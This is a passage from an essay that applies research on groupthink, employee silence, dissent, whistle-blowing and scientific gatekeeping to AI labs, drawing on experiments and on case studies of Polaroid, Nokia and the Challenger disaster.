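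Members of Flowers's groups felt equally free to express opinions under both kinds of leader. Staff surveyed at a lab could therefore say they feel able to speak up even while their managers keep useful facts out of the discussion by announcing their own view first. Counting what people bring up would be a better test.

Turner and colleagues tested cohesion and threat together. They divided 180 undergraduates into 60 groups of three and gave them a factory problem in which a slow, ageing worker was holding up an assembly line. To create cohesion, they had half the groups wear name tags with a group name and list what their members had in common. The other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, they filmed half the groups and told them that recordings of badly functioning groups would be used in training courses. Coders rated each solution from 1 to 7.

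| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive groups | 3.40 | 2.39 |
| Non-cohesive groups | 2.32 | 3.87 |

Cohesion or threat alone seemed to improve decisions, but the two together did not. Groups with neither did as badly as groups with both, so a poor decision does not prove groupthink. Cohesive groups were more confident and saw less risk in their solutions, as Janis would expect, but contrary to his model, their members were also more comfortable raising disagreements.

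The difference between 3.40 and 2.39 could have been chance, but a later experiment with 41 cohesive groups produced a similar one. Unthreatened groups scored 3.66 and threatened ones 2.17. Turner and colleagues gave some threatened groups an excuse by playing music and telling them it would probably harm their performance. These groups scored 3.68. The music itself had made no difference in a pretest, which suggests that the threatened groups had been protecting their image at the expense of solving the problem. If labs work the same way, staff at a company known for its caution may find a warning easier to accept when it concerns a problem every lab has.

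### Why cohesion was a weak predictor

Janis thought cohesion was the most important condition for groupthink, but the word covers several things. Researchers have created cohesion by using groups of friends, by telling strangers that their personalities match, and by offering a prize. Esser reports a meta-analysis of nine experiments by Brian Mullen and colleagues, which found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. It found signs of harm in large groups whose members were bound by liking each other, but not where the bond was commitment to the task or pride in the group. A founding bet is mainly a commitment to a task, so this result is mildly reassuring for the labs.

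Friendship can also make disagreement safer. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, students who had worked together for 15 weeks censored themselves less than strangers did. The historical cases offer little variation in cohesion to learn from, because all eight decisions that Clark McCauley re-examined involved cohesive groups. He counted two of them as free of groupthink.

The Watergate case suggests that the desire to belong to a group may explain suppressed dissent better than cohesion does. Bertram Raven found that Nixon's advisers did not much like one another, but all badly wanted to belong to the group and be central to it. A friendly team at a lab is probably a good sign. It is more worrying when a lab that many consider the most important workplace in the world offers jobs that people would do almost anything to keep.

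McCauley also asked whether group members believed in the decisions they supported. They did in four of his six groupthink decisions. In the other two, on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some members went along in public while privately disagreeing. He found hints that this happens more in groups whose members differ from one another. If so, a lab that recruits only believers will tend towards sincere agreement, while one that recruits more widely may get silent doubters unless it also gives them a way to speak.

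Making groups answer for their decisions can help. In experiments by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, groups that expected to do so took fewer risks and found it harder to agree. But Kroon and colleagues argued that accountability would not protect a group gripped by shared optimism about a great success, as opposed to one that dreads failure. Both moods are easy to find in frontier labs.

Esser thought in 1998 that it was too early to judge groupthink theory, and progress after that was slow. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. The parts about directive leaders and poor procedures have held up best, and neither depends on what the group believes about technology.

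### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can also choose badly when nobody is under pressure. In a hidden profile, the members together have enough information to find the best option, but each member's share points to a worse one. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates. Candidate A has six merits and three faults, while B has three merits and six faults. All the judges know A's three faults and B's three merits, but each knows only two of A's merits and two of B's faults, different from those the other judges know. Each judge therefore sees more faults than merits in A and more merits than faults in B, and they vote unanimously for B.

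In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus gave students a task of this kind, asking groups of four to choose a student president. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 18 percent when the information was divided among members to form a hidden profile. Members could have put all the information together by talking, but they mostly discussed what they all already knew.

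This happens partly because a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the chance that the group hears it is

$1-(1-p)^n$

If each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a group of three has a 30 percent chance of hearing a fact known to one member and a 66 percent chance of hearing a fact known to all three. In a group of six, the chance rises to 88 percent for a fact everyone knows but stays at 30 percent for a fact only one member knows. Members also prefer to mention facts that support their initial favourite, according to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), so a fact that only one member knows is even less likely to come up if it counts against the favourite.

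A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer, but spent more of that time on facts that all members already knew.

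A lab could approve a dangerous model without suppressing anyone. Suppose one engineer has seen an odd result in training, a tester has one disturbing transcript, and a third person knows that the monitoring software was down for a day. None of them is worried enough to object, and everybody at the meeting has seen the excellent benchmark scores. If the chair asked whether anyone had concerns, nobody would speak up, because nobody has a concern yet. The chair would have to ask each person what they had seen.

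### Putting more into a failing choice

Other experiments have tested commitment itself. Barry Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play the financial vice-president of a company. Half chose which of the company's two divisions should get $10 million for research, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them how the chosen division had done over the next five years and gave them $20 million more to split between the two divisions.

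Students whose chosen division had failed gave it $13.1 million on average, while those whose choice had succeeded gave $9.2 million. Students who had inherited the failing choice gave only $9.4 million, although the division's need was the same, so the extra money seems to have come from a wish to prove the first decision right. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined decades of later research and confirmed that people tend to invest more in a failing course if they were responsible for starting it.

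Staw's result applies only awkwardly to scaling, which has mostly delivered the capabilities its supporters expected. People who invest more in a success are not escalating in his sense. The result is more relevant to a lab whose chosen safety method has started to fail. It suggests that the people who picked the method should not decide whether to keep it.

### Real and assigned dissent

Nemeth doubted that a group could solve the problem of unanimity by appointing somebody to disagree, and she tested this twice. She describes the first experiment in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. All of them favoured a low sum. The messages they saw were scripted. Some participants saw only agreement, while others saw one person argue for a high sum. That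 person appeared either to be sincere or to be playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request, and made the same arguments in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons why they had been right.

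Devil's advocates may be less effective than sincere dissenters because groups assume they do not mean what they say. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to disagree with the assigned case, and one known to believe it. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and members then proposed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the assigned kinds. Even the advocate known to believe the assigned case did no better than the others, which suggests that being asked to dissent was enough to remove the benefit.

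Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, however, found that devil's advocates led to better decisions than an "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive a recommendation that nobody criticises. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that past research favoured arranged conflict over expert advice without conflict. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate also made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

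These findings are compatible because Schwenk compared an assigned devil's advocate with no critic, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter. They also measured different things. An advocate can improve a decision by supplying a missing argument or exposing a weak assumption, even if nobody believes the advocate. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, which depend more on whether people start to doubt themselves. A sincere dissenter gives them a reason to doubt by showing that a colleague with the same evidence reached another conclusion. An assigned critic doesn't show this, and so may also be a poor substitute for Asch's ally.

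Preparation probably matters too. Nemeth's advocates only delivered scripted arguments. A critic with several days to study the evidence might find problems nobody had noticed, and might end up believing they are real. A lab with few doubters left should therefore give an assigned critic time and access to the evidence, not just a turn to speak. Turner and colleagues warn that appointing a devil's advocate can backfire if the group sees it as another threat to its image.

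### An hour in a laboratory and years in a lab

Most participants in these experiments were students who had no stake in the answer and would not have to work together afterwards. They conformed even about the length of a line, which shows how little pressure it takes. One might expect lab staff to conform more, because they have salaries, shares and reputations at risk and face questions much less clear than Asch's. But they also know their subject, have colleagues they trust, and have far stronger reasons to avoid a mistake. The experiments can't show which set of differences matters more.

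A few experimenters used more experienced people. For example, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner followed fast-rising middle managers over repeated sessions in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989). The researchers still chose the problem and supplied the facts. OpenTextBC cautions that laboratory groups generally get more information than real ones would have. Hidden-profile experiments also have a right answer, whereas a safety team may not learn for years whether its warning was justified.

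More importantly, hardly any of these participants were committed to a technical approach. The experiments can show that a directive leader keeps facts out of a discussion, but not whether a leader who believes in scaling does this more than one who does not. To test that, researchers could give engineers at several companies the same ambiguous safety evidence and vary whether it counts against their own company's method or a rival's.

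Staw's students came closest to having a bet of their own, and they became attached to it by making a single choice. Students who inherited the choice showed little attachment. This suggests that a lab's founders would find its bet hardest to reconsider, and that employees who arrived later would find it easier. But Staw assigned his students to inherit a decision, whereas lab employees chose to join the company and so have a decision of their own to justify.

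## Field studies of silence at work and of gatekeeping in science

Employees have more to lose by disagreeing than the students in Asch's experiments did, and many have seen what happened to a colleague who disagreed. Studies of employees are therefore more realistic than laboratory experiments, but they mostly have to rely on asking people why they keep quiet, which is weaker evidence about causes.

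### What employees keep to themselves

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people who took part-time management classes and worked full time in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 85 percent said they had at least once kept a concern from their bosses. The volunteers knew the interviews would be about speaking to people above them, so those with a grievance may have been more willing to take part.

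About half of the 40 people were generally comfortable raising concerns, and 23 percent said they were not. The other 27 percent, about eleven people, could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects. Most of these eleven felt able to discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems with the organisation. At a frontier lab, an engineer with the same habit would report a broken safety test but not ask whether the company's whole method is safe. But these people worked for ordinary employers, so dissent about an approach may be harder to voice in any workplace. That makes it difficult to blame such silence at a lab on its belief in scaling.

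Interviewees could give more than one reason for their silence.

| Reason | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to criticism | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
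| Fear of upsetting or harming somebody else | 20% |
| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

Retaliation ranks surprisingly low on the list, so a company could stop punishing critics and still have many silent employees. Milliken and colleagues suggest why employees fear even a label. Once coworkers think of Joe as a troublemaker, they hear his questions as attacks and stop inviting him to discussions. He then struggles to get the information and help he needs, his work suffers, and his poor work seems to confirm that he was never worth listening to. AI researchers depend heavily on colleagues for code, data and computing time, so a label could seriously hinder their work even if no manager decided to punish them.

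Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the problem too and were just as reluctant to mention it. This is the reverse of a hidden profile, because everyone except the boss has the facts.

Some employees stay silent without weighing the risks of speaking up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation and moving on to surveys, to identify beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, they found that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place", and that people do not always feel afraid.

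*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a short summary of the research, lists five of these beliefs. Employees assume that a boss identifies personally with whatever they want to criticise. They think that they need solid data or a solution before speaking up, that they should not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss, and that speaking up will harm their careers. These beliefs helped explain silence even after the researchers accounted for other causes.

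A founding bet could make two of the beliefs much stronger. If a lab's leaders made their names with scaling, employees can see that those leaders identify with it. And, as Kuhn's argument suggests, a researcher who doubts the whole method will rarely have solid data or a solution to offer. Nobody seems to have checked whether lab staff hold these beliefs more strongly than other employees. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, found the beliefs generally stable in laboratory and field studies, so a more approachable manager may not be enough to change them.

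Employees may also stay silent because of leaders above their direct manager. James Detert and Linda Treviño held 89 interviews in four units of a large high-technology company, choosing units that had scored high or low on the company's survey about speaking up. According to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, employees often explained their silence by referring to leaders two to five levels above them. A safety researcher could therefore trust their team lead completely and still stay silent because of the leaders three levels up who decide how to spend the computing budget.

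People also keep more to themselves when they feel powerless. *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (NYU Stern), by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, reports this result from a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. The effect was weaker when people thought their supervisor was open to hearing from them.

### Psychological safety

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units, expecting the best teams to make the fewest. Instead, the better-led units had more errors on record. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to report errors, not that they made more of them. She still cited this pattern in a later interview with Great Place To Work to explain why high-performing teams report more errors. The study covered only eight units, and she arrived at the explanation after seeing the result. Still, it suggests that complaint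 counts can mislead, since a lab with many recorded safety concerns may be healthier than one with none.

Edmondson later studied 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer. In 1999 she defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that nobody will suffer for taking a social risk, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. Teams that felt safer were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss their errors.

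Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. After they corrected for imprecise questionnaires, individuals' sense of safety correlated at 0.62 with learning behaviour, 0.52 with sharing information and 0.31 with voice, or speaking up. The modest figure for voice comes from eight samples and 4,758 people. If both measures follow a normal distribution, someone who feels safer than the median employee has about a 60 percent chance of also speaking up more than the median, compared with about 40 percent for someone who feels less safe.

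Some of the other correlations are smaller when measured better. Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.40 with subjective ratings of job performance, but only 0.07 with objective measures. Its correlation with good relations with leaders was 0.45 when the same person rated both and 0.29 when different people did. Published studies also reported a larger correlation with job performance (0.54) than unpublished ones (0.19). Frazier and colleagues could not run all of these checks on voice itself, so its correlation of 0.31 may be somewhat too high.

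According to Psych Safety's *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, Liu and colleagues reviewed 217 studies in 2024 and found that all of them relied on self-reports and none observed behaviour. People who report feeling safe may never have had anything risky to say.

Newer research suggests that silence is more than a failure to speak up. Psych Safety describes a 2021 meta-analysis and six-month study by Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan, which found that silence and speaking up had largely separate causes. People spoke up mainly when they thought it would make a difference, and kept quiet mainly when they felt unsafe. In *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, Lainidi, Johnson and Griffin (2025) found across 84 studies covering 34,975 people that burnout is more strongly associated with silence than with speaking up.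 A lab can therefore have a lot of both. For example, its staff may constantly argue about testing because they often win those arguments, but never mention their doubts about scaling because they feel unsafe doing so.

*A meta-analytic structural equation modeling analysis of the relationship between voice behavior*, published in 2026, reports a correlation of 0.46 between voice, meaning employees speaking up at work, and transformational leadership, in which leaders inspire staff with a shared vision. This counts against the idea that a leader's conviction silences people, because the correlation should be negative if strong visions suppressed voice in general. But employees can speak up a lot by suggesting better ways to achieve the vision. To test the claim about founding bets, researchers would have to count criticisms of the vision separately.

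Two field trials show that companies can make employees feel somewhat safer. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, used data on over 500 teams and 4,300 employees at a global healthcare company. They encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings and randomly varied the topic. Meetings about employees' psychological needs raised psychological safety, while meetings about carrying out tasks raised it only in teams where it was already moderate.

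The second trial, *Effectiveness of a Group-Based Psychological Safety Intervention to Prevent Workplace Bullying*, raised ordinary employees' sense of safety with their supervisors and teams by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while the control group's fell. Managers showed no significant change. A lab could copy either programme cheaply, but making staff feel safer is only a first step. An employee can use a one-to-one meeting to say that scaling is a mistake, but the meeting doesn't give the manager any power to act on that concern.

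### Whistle-blowing and retaliation

Janet Near and Marcia Miceli define whistle-blowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. That includes telling a senior manager. Miceli and Near found that nearly everybody who goes to a regulator or a newspaper has tried to report the problem internally first. A public complaint from a lab employee is therefore often a sign that an internal one has failed.

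Retaliation is common but far from certain. In surveys of US federal employees, about a fifth of those who had reported wrongdoing under their own names said in the early 1980s that they had suffered retaliation, and more than a third said so in 1992. These figures rely on employees' own judgement of why they lost a promotion, and they exclude people who had already quit or been dismissed.

Near and Miceli found retaliation more likely when whistle-blowers lacked support from their managers, when the wrongdoing was serious and when they reported it outside the organization. In 2005 Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. The circumstances of a case seemed to predict retaliation better than the whistle-blower's personal traits did. They also found that personal traits, circumstances and the type of wrongdoing were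 more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they actually reported it. A lab should therefore be wary of a survey in which most of its staff say they would report a serious danger.

In 2026, *Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers* found that British radiographers who had experienced more bullying also saw more risk in raising concerns (a correlation of about 0.51). The radiographers named retaliation, damage to their reputations and lack of anonymity as the main obstacles to speaking up. Because the survey measured everything at one time, it can't show whether bullying causes a poor climate for speaking up or results from one.

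Most of this research concerns wrongdoing. Concealing a failed safety test easily fits Near and Miceli's definition, but training a larger network out of a sincere belief in scaling does not. Their argument about power, that an organisation is less likely to give up a practice the more it depends on it, is easier to apply. A frontier lab depends on scaling more than on any single product, so it should resist a critic of scaling more than a critic of one release. But a lab that had lost all faith in scaling and still depended on it for income would behave the same way, so this resistance would not show whether belief or money was the cause.

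### When start-ups change their founders' plans

James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied something closer to a founding bet. Starting in the mid-1990s, they followed nearly 200 young technology firms in Silicon Valley for the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, and asked founders how they had originally planned to attract people, choose recruits and control the work.

The founders' answers fell into a few types. Founders with an "engineering" model hired for specific skills and relied on interesting work and peer pressure. Those with a "star" model hired for exceptional talent and left people largely alone, while those with a "commitment" model looked for people who would fit in and feel attached to the company. Some planned a bureaucracy with formal rules, and others intended only to pay people and tell them what to do.

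Companies whose founders had planned a bureaucracy later employed more managers and administrators than similar companies whose founders had counted on commitment. In *Labor Pains* (2001), Baron, Hannan and Burton found that more employees left after a company changed its founders' model, and that their departure hurt the company's later performance. Most of the extra departures were among the longest-serving employees, which the researchers attributed to disenchantment. Later work on the same firms linked such changes to a higher risk of failure.

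This supports Stinchcombe's idea that founding conditions last, here within individual companies. But the researchers could not assign changes at random, and a start-up running out of money is more likely both to reorganise and to fail. A founder who describes an original plan years later may also make it sound neater than it was.

The Stanford models also described how companies employed people, not what technology they used. DeepMind could move from game-playing programs to language models without necessarily changing how it hired or managed people, so a change of method might be much less disruptive than these results imply. The comparison is closer for a lab such as Anthropic, which people joined partly because of its technical bet. Dropping scaling could drive away its longest-serving staff, who know most about its AI models. That risk would give its leaders a good reason to resist a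 critic even if they privately thought the critic was right.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim in academic biology and medicine in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019).

1. From a list of 12,935 leading life scientists, they picked out the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61, and 41 percent died suddenly.
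2. They took the papers each of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in their last five years. For every paper, the database PubMed found related articles by comparing titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Each set of related articles counted as a small subfield, which gave 3,076 of them. PubMed ignored citations and co-authorship, so a rival's article was as likely to be included as a friend's.
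3. For comparison, they found papers from the same journals and years by living scientists of similar age, with similar numbers of authors and citations. These papers gave another 31,142 subfields.
4. They counted the articles in every subfield each year, leaving out the star's own, and separated authors who had written with the star from those who never had. They then compared how the counts changed after a death with how they changed over the same years in the matched subfields.

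After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer articles in the subfield than the comparison predicted. Everyone else published 8.6 percent more. That increase is relative, because these small subfields were mostly past their peak. Suppose, for example, that outsiders' output fell from 10 articles a year to 9 in the matched subfields, and from 10 to 9.77 where the star had died. The effect of the death would be

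$\frac{9.77/10}{9/10} \approx 1.086$

or an increase of 8.6 percent. The gap grew over time, and after five years the newcomers had made up for everything the collaborators had stopped publishing.

The newcomers' output of articles that ended up among the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while that of little-cited articles did not rise. Most of the growth came from people who had hardly published in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

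No other study of gatekeeping offers causal evidence this strong. When a powerful person loses influence or changes jobs, something in the field is often the reason, whereas a scientist's death at 61 is unrelated to whether outsiders are about to publish. The two groups of subfields followed parallel trends before the deaths, and the main results held when Azoulay and colleagues looked only at sudden deaths.

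It is less clear how the stars kept outsiders away. Few can have done it by blocking grants or papers, because in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. The increase was largest after the deaths of the most cited scientists. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a famous figure was enough to deter outsiders. But some outsiders may have had no unwelcome ideas and stayed away because they expected the star to reach the best results first.

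A star scientist's collaborators may also have kept outsiders out of the field after the star was gone. Among subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist, outsiders' output rose by about 14 percent where few of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels, and did not rise where many had. Outsiders' output also rose by 22 percent in subfields whose articles covered varied topics, compared with 7 percent in subfields whose articles were closely alike, though chance could explain that difference. These comparisons show only correlations, since close-knit subfields may differ from loose ones in many other ways.

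A frontier lab resembles the subfields that were hardest to enter. Its people share a method and often a history, and its best-known researchers may discourage rival ideas without intending to. A young employee can see whose work is admired and decide not to propose a different approach. This would be hard to detect in a survey about fear or retaliation, because no one has threatened the employee or turned down a proposal.

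AI labs differ greatly from academic biology. An outsider in biology could bring their own grant and laboratory, while someone with a rival method inside an AI lab needs computing power that its leaders control. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to have the advantage in fields that need expensive, specialised equipment. They leave industrial research as an open question, partly because market signals guide what companies work on. A company that sees a competitor succeed with another method might change course much faster than a university department would.

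The newcomers also did not overturn what their fields believed, so they were more like someone with a new way to train the same networks than someone who thinks scaling is unsafe. The study measured articles, not warnings. It is unclear whether science as a whole gained, because the newcomers had moved from other subjects and their total output did not rise. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may help a young field by letting people build on shared assumptions, much as Kuhn argued.

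Repeating the test inside AI companies would be difficult. Senior researchers often leave because of a dispute over the approach in question, so a change after they leave could result from the dispute rather than from their departure. A study would need departures unrelated to the work, and records of what other staff proposed before and after. Such departures are rare, and labs seldom publish the proposals they reject.

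## Firms and agencies that missed warnings about their own technology

Companies seldom publish the ideas they reject, but after a collapse or a fatal accident, outsiders can sometimes read the memos and question the people who wrote them. Such records exist for Polaroid, Nokia and NASA. Some employees at each organization saw the problem early, but their warnings failed at different points.

### Polaroid

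Polaroid sold instant cameras and earned its profit on the film. According to Davies's slides for an MIT course, the company believed that large, long-term research leads to great products, which create their own markets. Sales growth of 23 percent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s supported this belief. The SX-70 of 1972, the first fully integrated instant camera and film system, made the cover of Life magazine, but Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why some technical decisions are too important to leave to engineers* (2008) says it required huge organisational and strategic sacrifices.

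Polaroid's faith in research helped it notice digital photography. In the late 1980s it spent over 40 percent of its research and development budget on digital imaging, according to Imperial College London. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, examined why so little came of this. Polaroid's engineers learned the new technology well, but the senior managers who decided what to fund still believed that a photography company makes its money on film. According to an account of the study on Enterprise Garage, a business blog, Polaroid had a megapixel camera in the early 1990s but did not sell one until 1996. Meanwhile it spent far more on Helios, a medical-imaging system that used its own film. It also hired digital engineers from outside, but nearly all of them later left.

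A made-up example shows why the managers' view seemed sensible. Suppose the owner of an instant camera buys ten packs of film a year for five years, and Polaroid earns $4 on each pack, or $200 in total. If Polaroid earns $60 on a digital camera and nothing afterward, it loses $140 on every customer who switches. That is correct as long as those customers would otherwise keep buying film. Once a competitor sells digital cameras, Polaroid earns $60 from a customer who switches if it sells them too, and nothing if it doesn't.

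Polaroid's engineers built the camera and showed it to their managers. Nobody had to silence them, but the company failed to act on their work. Commitment to a technology explains little of this, since Polaroid funded the prototype because it believed in research, then kept it off the market because of its beliefs about profit. An AI lab could make the same mistake by funding good safety research and then not using the results because they do not fit its products.

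*Polaroid*, by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, suggests that the failure of Polavision, an instant home-movie system, also made Polaroid's managers cautious. Launching a digital camera earlier might not have saved the company. It was a top seller of digital cameras by the late 1990s and still went bankrupt in 2001.

### Nokia

Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007. By 2010 its share had fallen to 34 percent, and it still had no convincing competitor to Apple's iPhone. It later left the phone business. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) used 76 interviews with managers, engineers and outside experts to find out why.

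Nokia's leaders had noticed the threat from the iPhone. They had good specifications for it about a year before it came out, and a colleague recalled that the chief executive raised touch screens at every executive meeting. Confidential documents from the time show that senior managers treated the threat as urgent. Vuori and Huy therefore reject the usual explanation that the leaders were too set in their ways to see the change coming.

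Senior managers feared competitors and investors, so they demanded new phones quickly. Middle managers were more afraid of their bosses. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, had a reputation for shouting at people in front of their colleagues, and even staff who had never met him knew the stories. This fear distorted progress reports. One middle manager remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart to make progress look better. A software unit that expected to be late would keep quiet until another unit admitted a delay, then ask for six more weeks.

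A senior Nokia manager recalled that phones came out a year or two late, but that in meetings they were always a month or two away. Because release always seemed so close, Nokia didn't start repairs that would take months. It kept patching Symbian, its ageing operating system, and never gave the programmers time to modernise it.

Leaders with more technical knowledge might have seen through the reports, but none of the most senior managers knew much about software. They also rewarded optimism. One software manager who called the deadlines impossible lost some of his responsibilities, while others won resources by promising to meet them. A few long-serving employees had enough money and reputation to speak bluntly, but their superiors sidelined them. Warnings therefore failed mainly because employees did not voice them, and secondarily because managers did not listen to the few who did.

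Commitment to a technology did matter at Nokia. Its leaders believed that the company had to own its operating system, while Samsung adopted Google's Android and prospered. One senior manager called buying in software "horrible", and another knew that Symbian had to go but feared that saying so publicly would ruin sales. When middle managers asked critical questions about the company's direction, senior managers told them to get on with implementation. But managers mostly concealed problems with schedules. A manager too frightened to report a six-month delay was unlikely to suggest that Nokia stop writing its own operating system. However, the fear and the quarterly sales targets would probably have distorted reports about any other technology too.

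Vuori and Huy interviewed people after the collapse, when middle managers had an obvious reason to blame their bosses. To guard against this, they asked people at different levels about the same events and looked for documents written at the time. For example, a consultant had reported a lack of courage at Nokia in 2007. Of 23 informants who saw the finished explanation, 21 agreed with it. Vuori and Huy also sent a summary to 331 former managers and especially asked for disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed it, but it is hard to know what the other 294 thought.

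*Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) describes how Nokia's board later tried to improve communication by setting new rules for talking with senior managers and asking for many strategic options instead of one, which made people less attached to the existing plan.

### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets that a pair of rubber O-rings should have sealed. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Memos and testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* trace the warnings over nine years.

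The first objections came from NASA. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design alone was unacceptable, and two further memos under his branch chief's name asked for changes. The Rogers Commission found no reply to the second memo. Thiokol did not believe the test showed a serious problem. By 1986 the two sides' positions had reversed, with Thiokol's engineers raising the alarm and Marshall's managers resisting it.

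In between, NASA and Thiokol kept accepting more damage:

1. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. The designers had expected no damage at all.
2. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and found in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. On this basis, NASA kept flying with damaged rings.
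3. To make sure that the rings sealed, technicians checked the joints with air at higher pressure. The air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. In the joints around the rocket nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent as the pressure increased.
4. After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that a nozzle ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, put a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every flight. The senior officials responsible for launches did not know that it existed.
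5. In December 1985, with no repair ready, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem as closed. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

Some Thiokol engineers were protesting by then. Roger Boisjoly warned in a July 1985 memo that a failed joint could cost lives, though he was willing to keep flying in ordinary weather while the team looked for a repair. In October, Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that other departments were delaying the repair team. Ebeling, unlike Boisjoly, objected to the approach itself. He thought a rubber seal should never face a rocket's heat, and told the Commission that the entire solid rocket industry took a different view. By his own account, he had not voiced this objection "to the right people".

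The evening before the launch, the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F. In a teleconference, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that a new temperature rule might delay the flight until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson used sketches and photographs to argue against launching, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager present told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol then recommended launching.

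How clear was the warning? Boisjoly admitted that he could not put a number on the danger, and somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. The engineers' charts covered the flights with damage but did not compare them with the flights without it. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. The joints of the type that failed had been damaged on all four flights below 65°F and on three of the 19 warmer ones. If cold made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones was

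$\frac{\binom{19}{3}}{\binom{23}{7}} = \frac{969}{245157} \approx 0.004$

or about 1 in 250. That is strong evidence, though not conclusive, because all four cold flights also came after the high-pressure leak checks began. The case against launching was better than the one that the engineers made.

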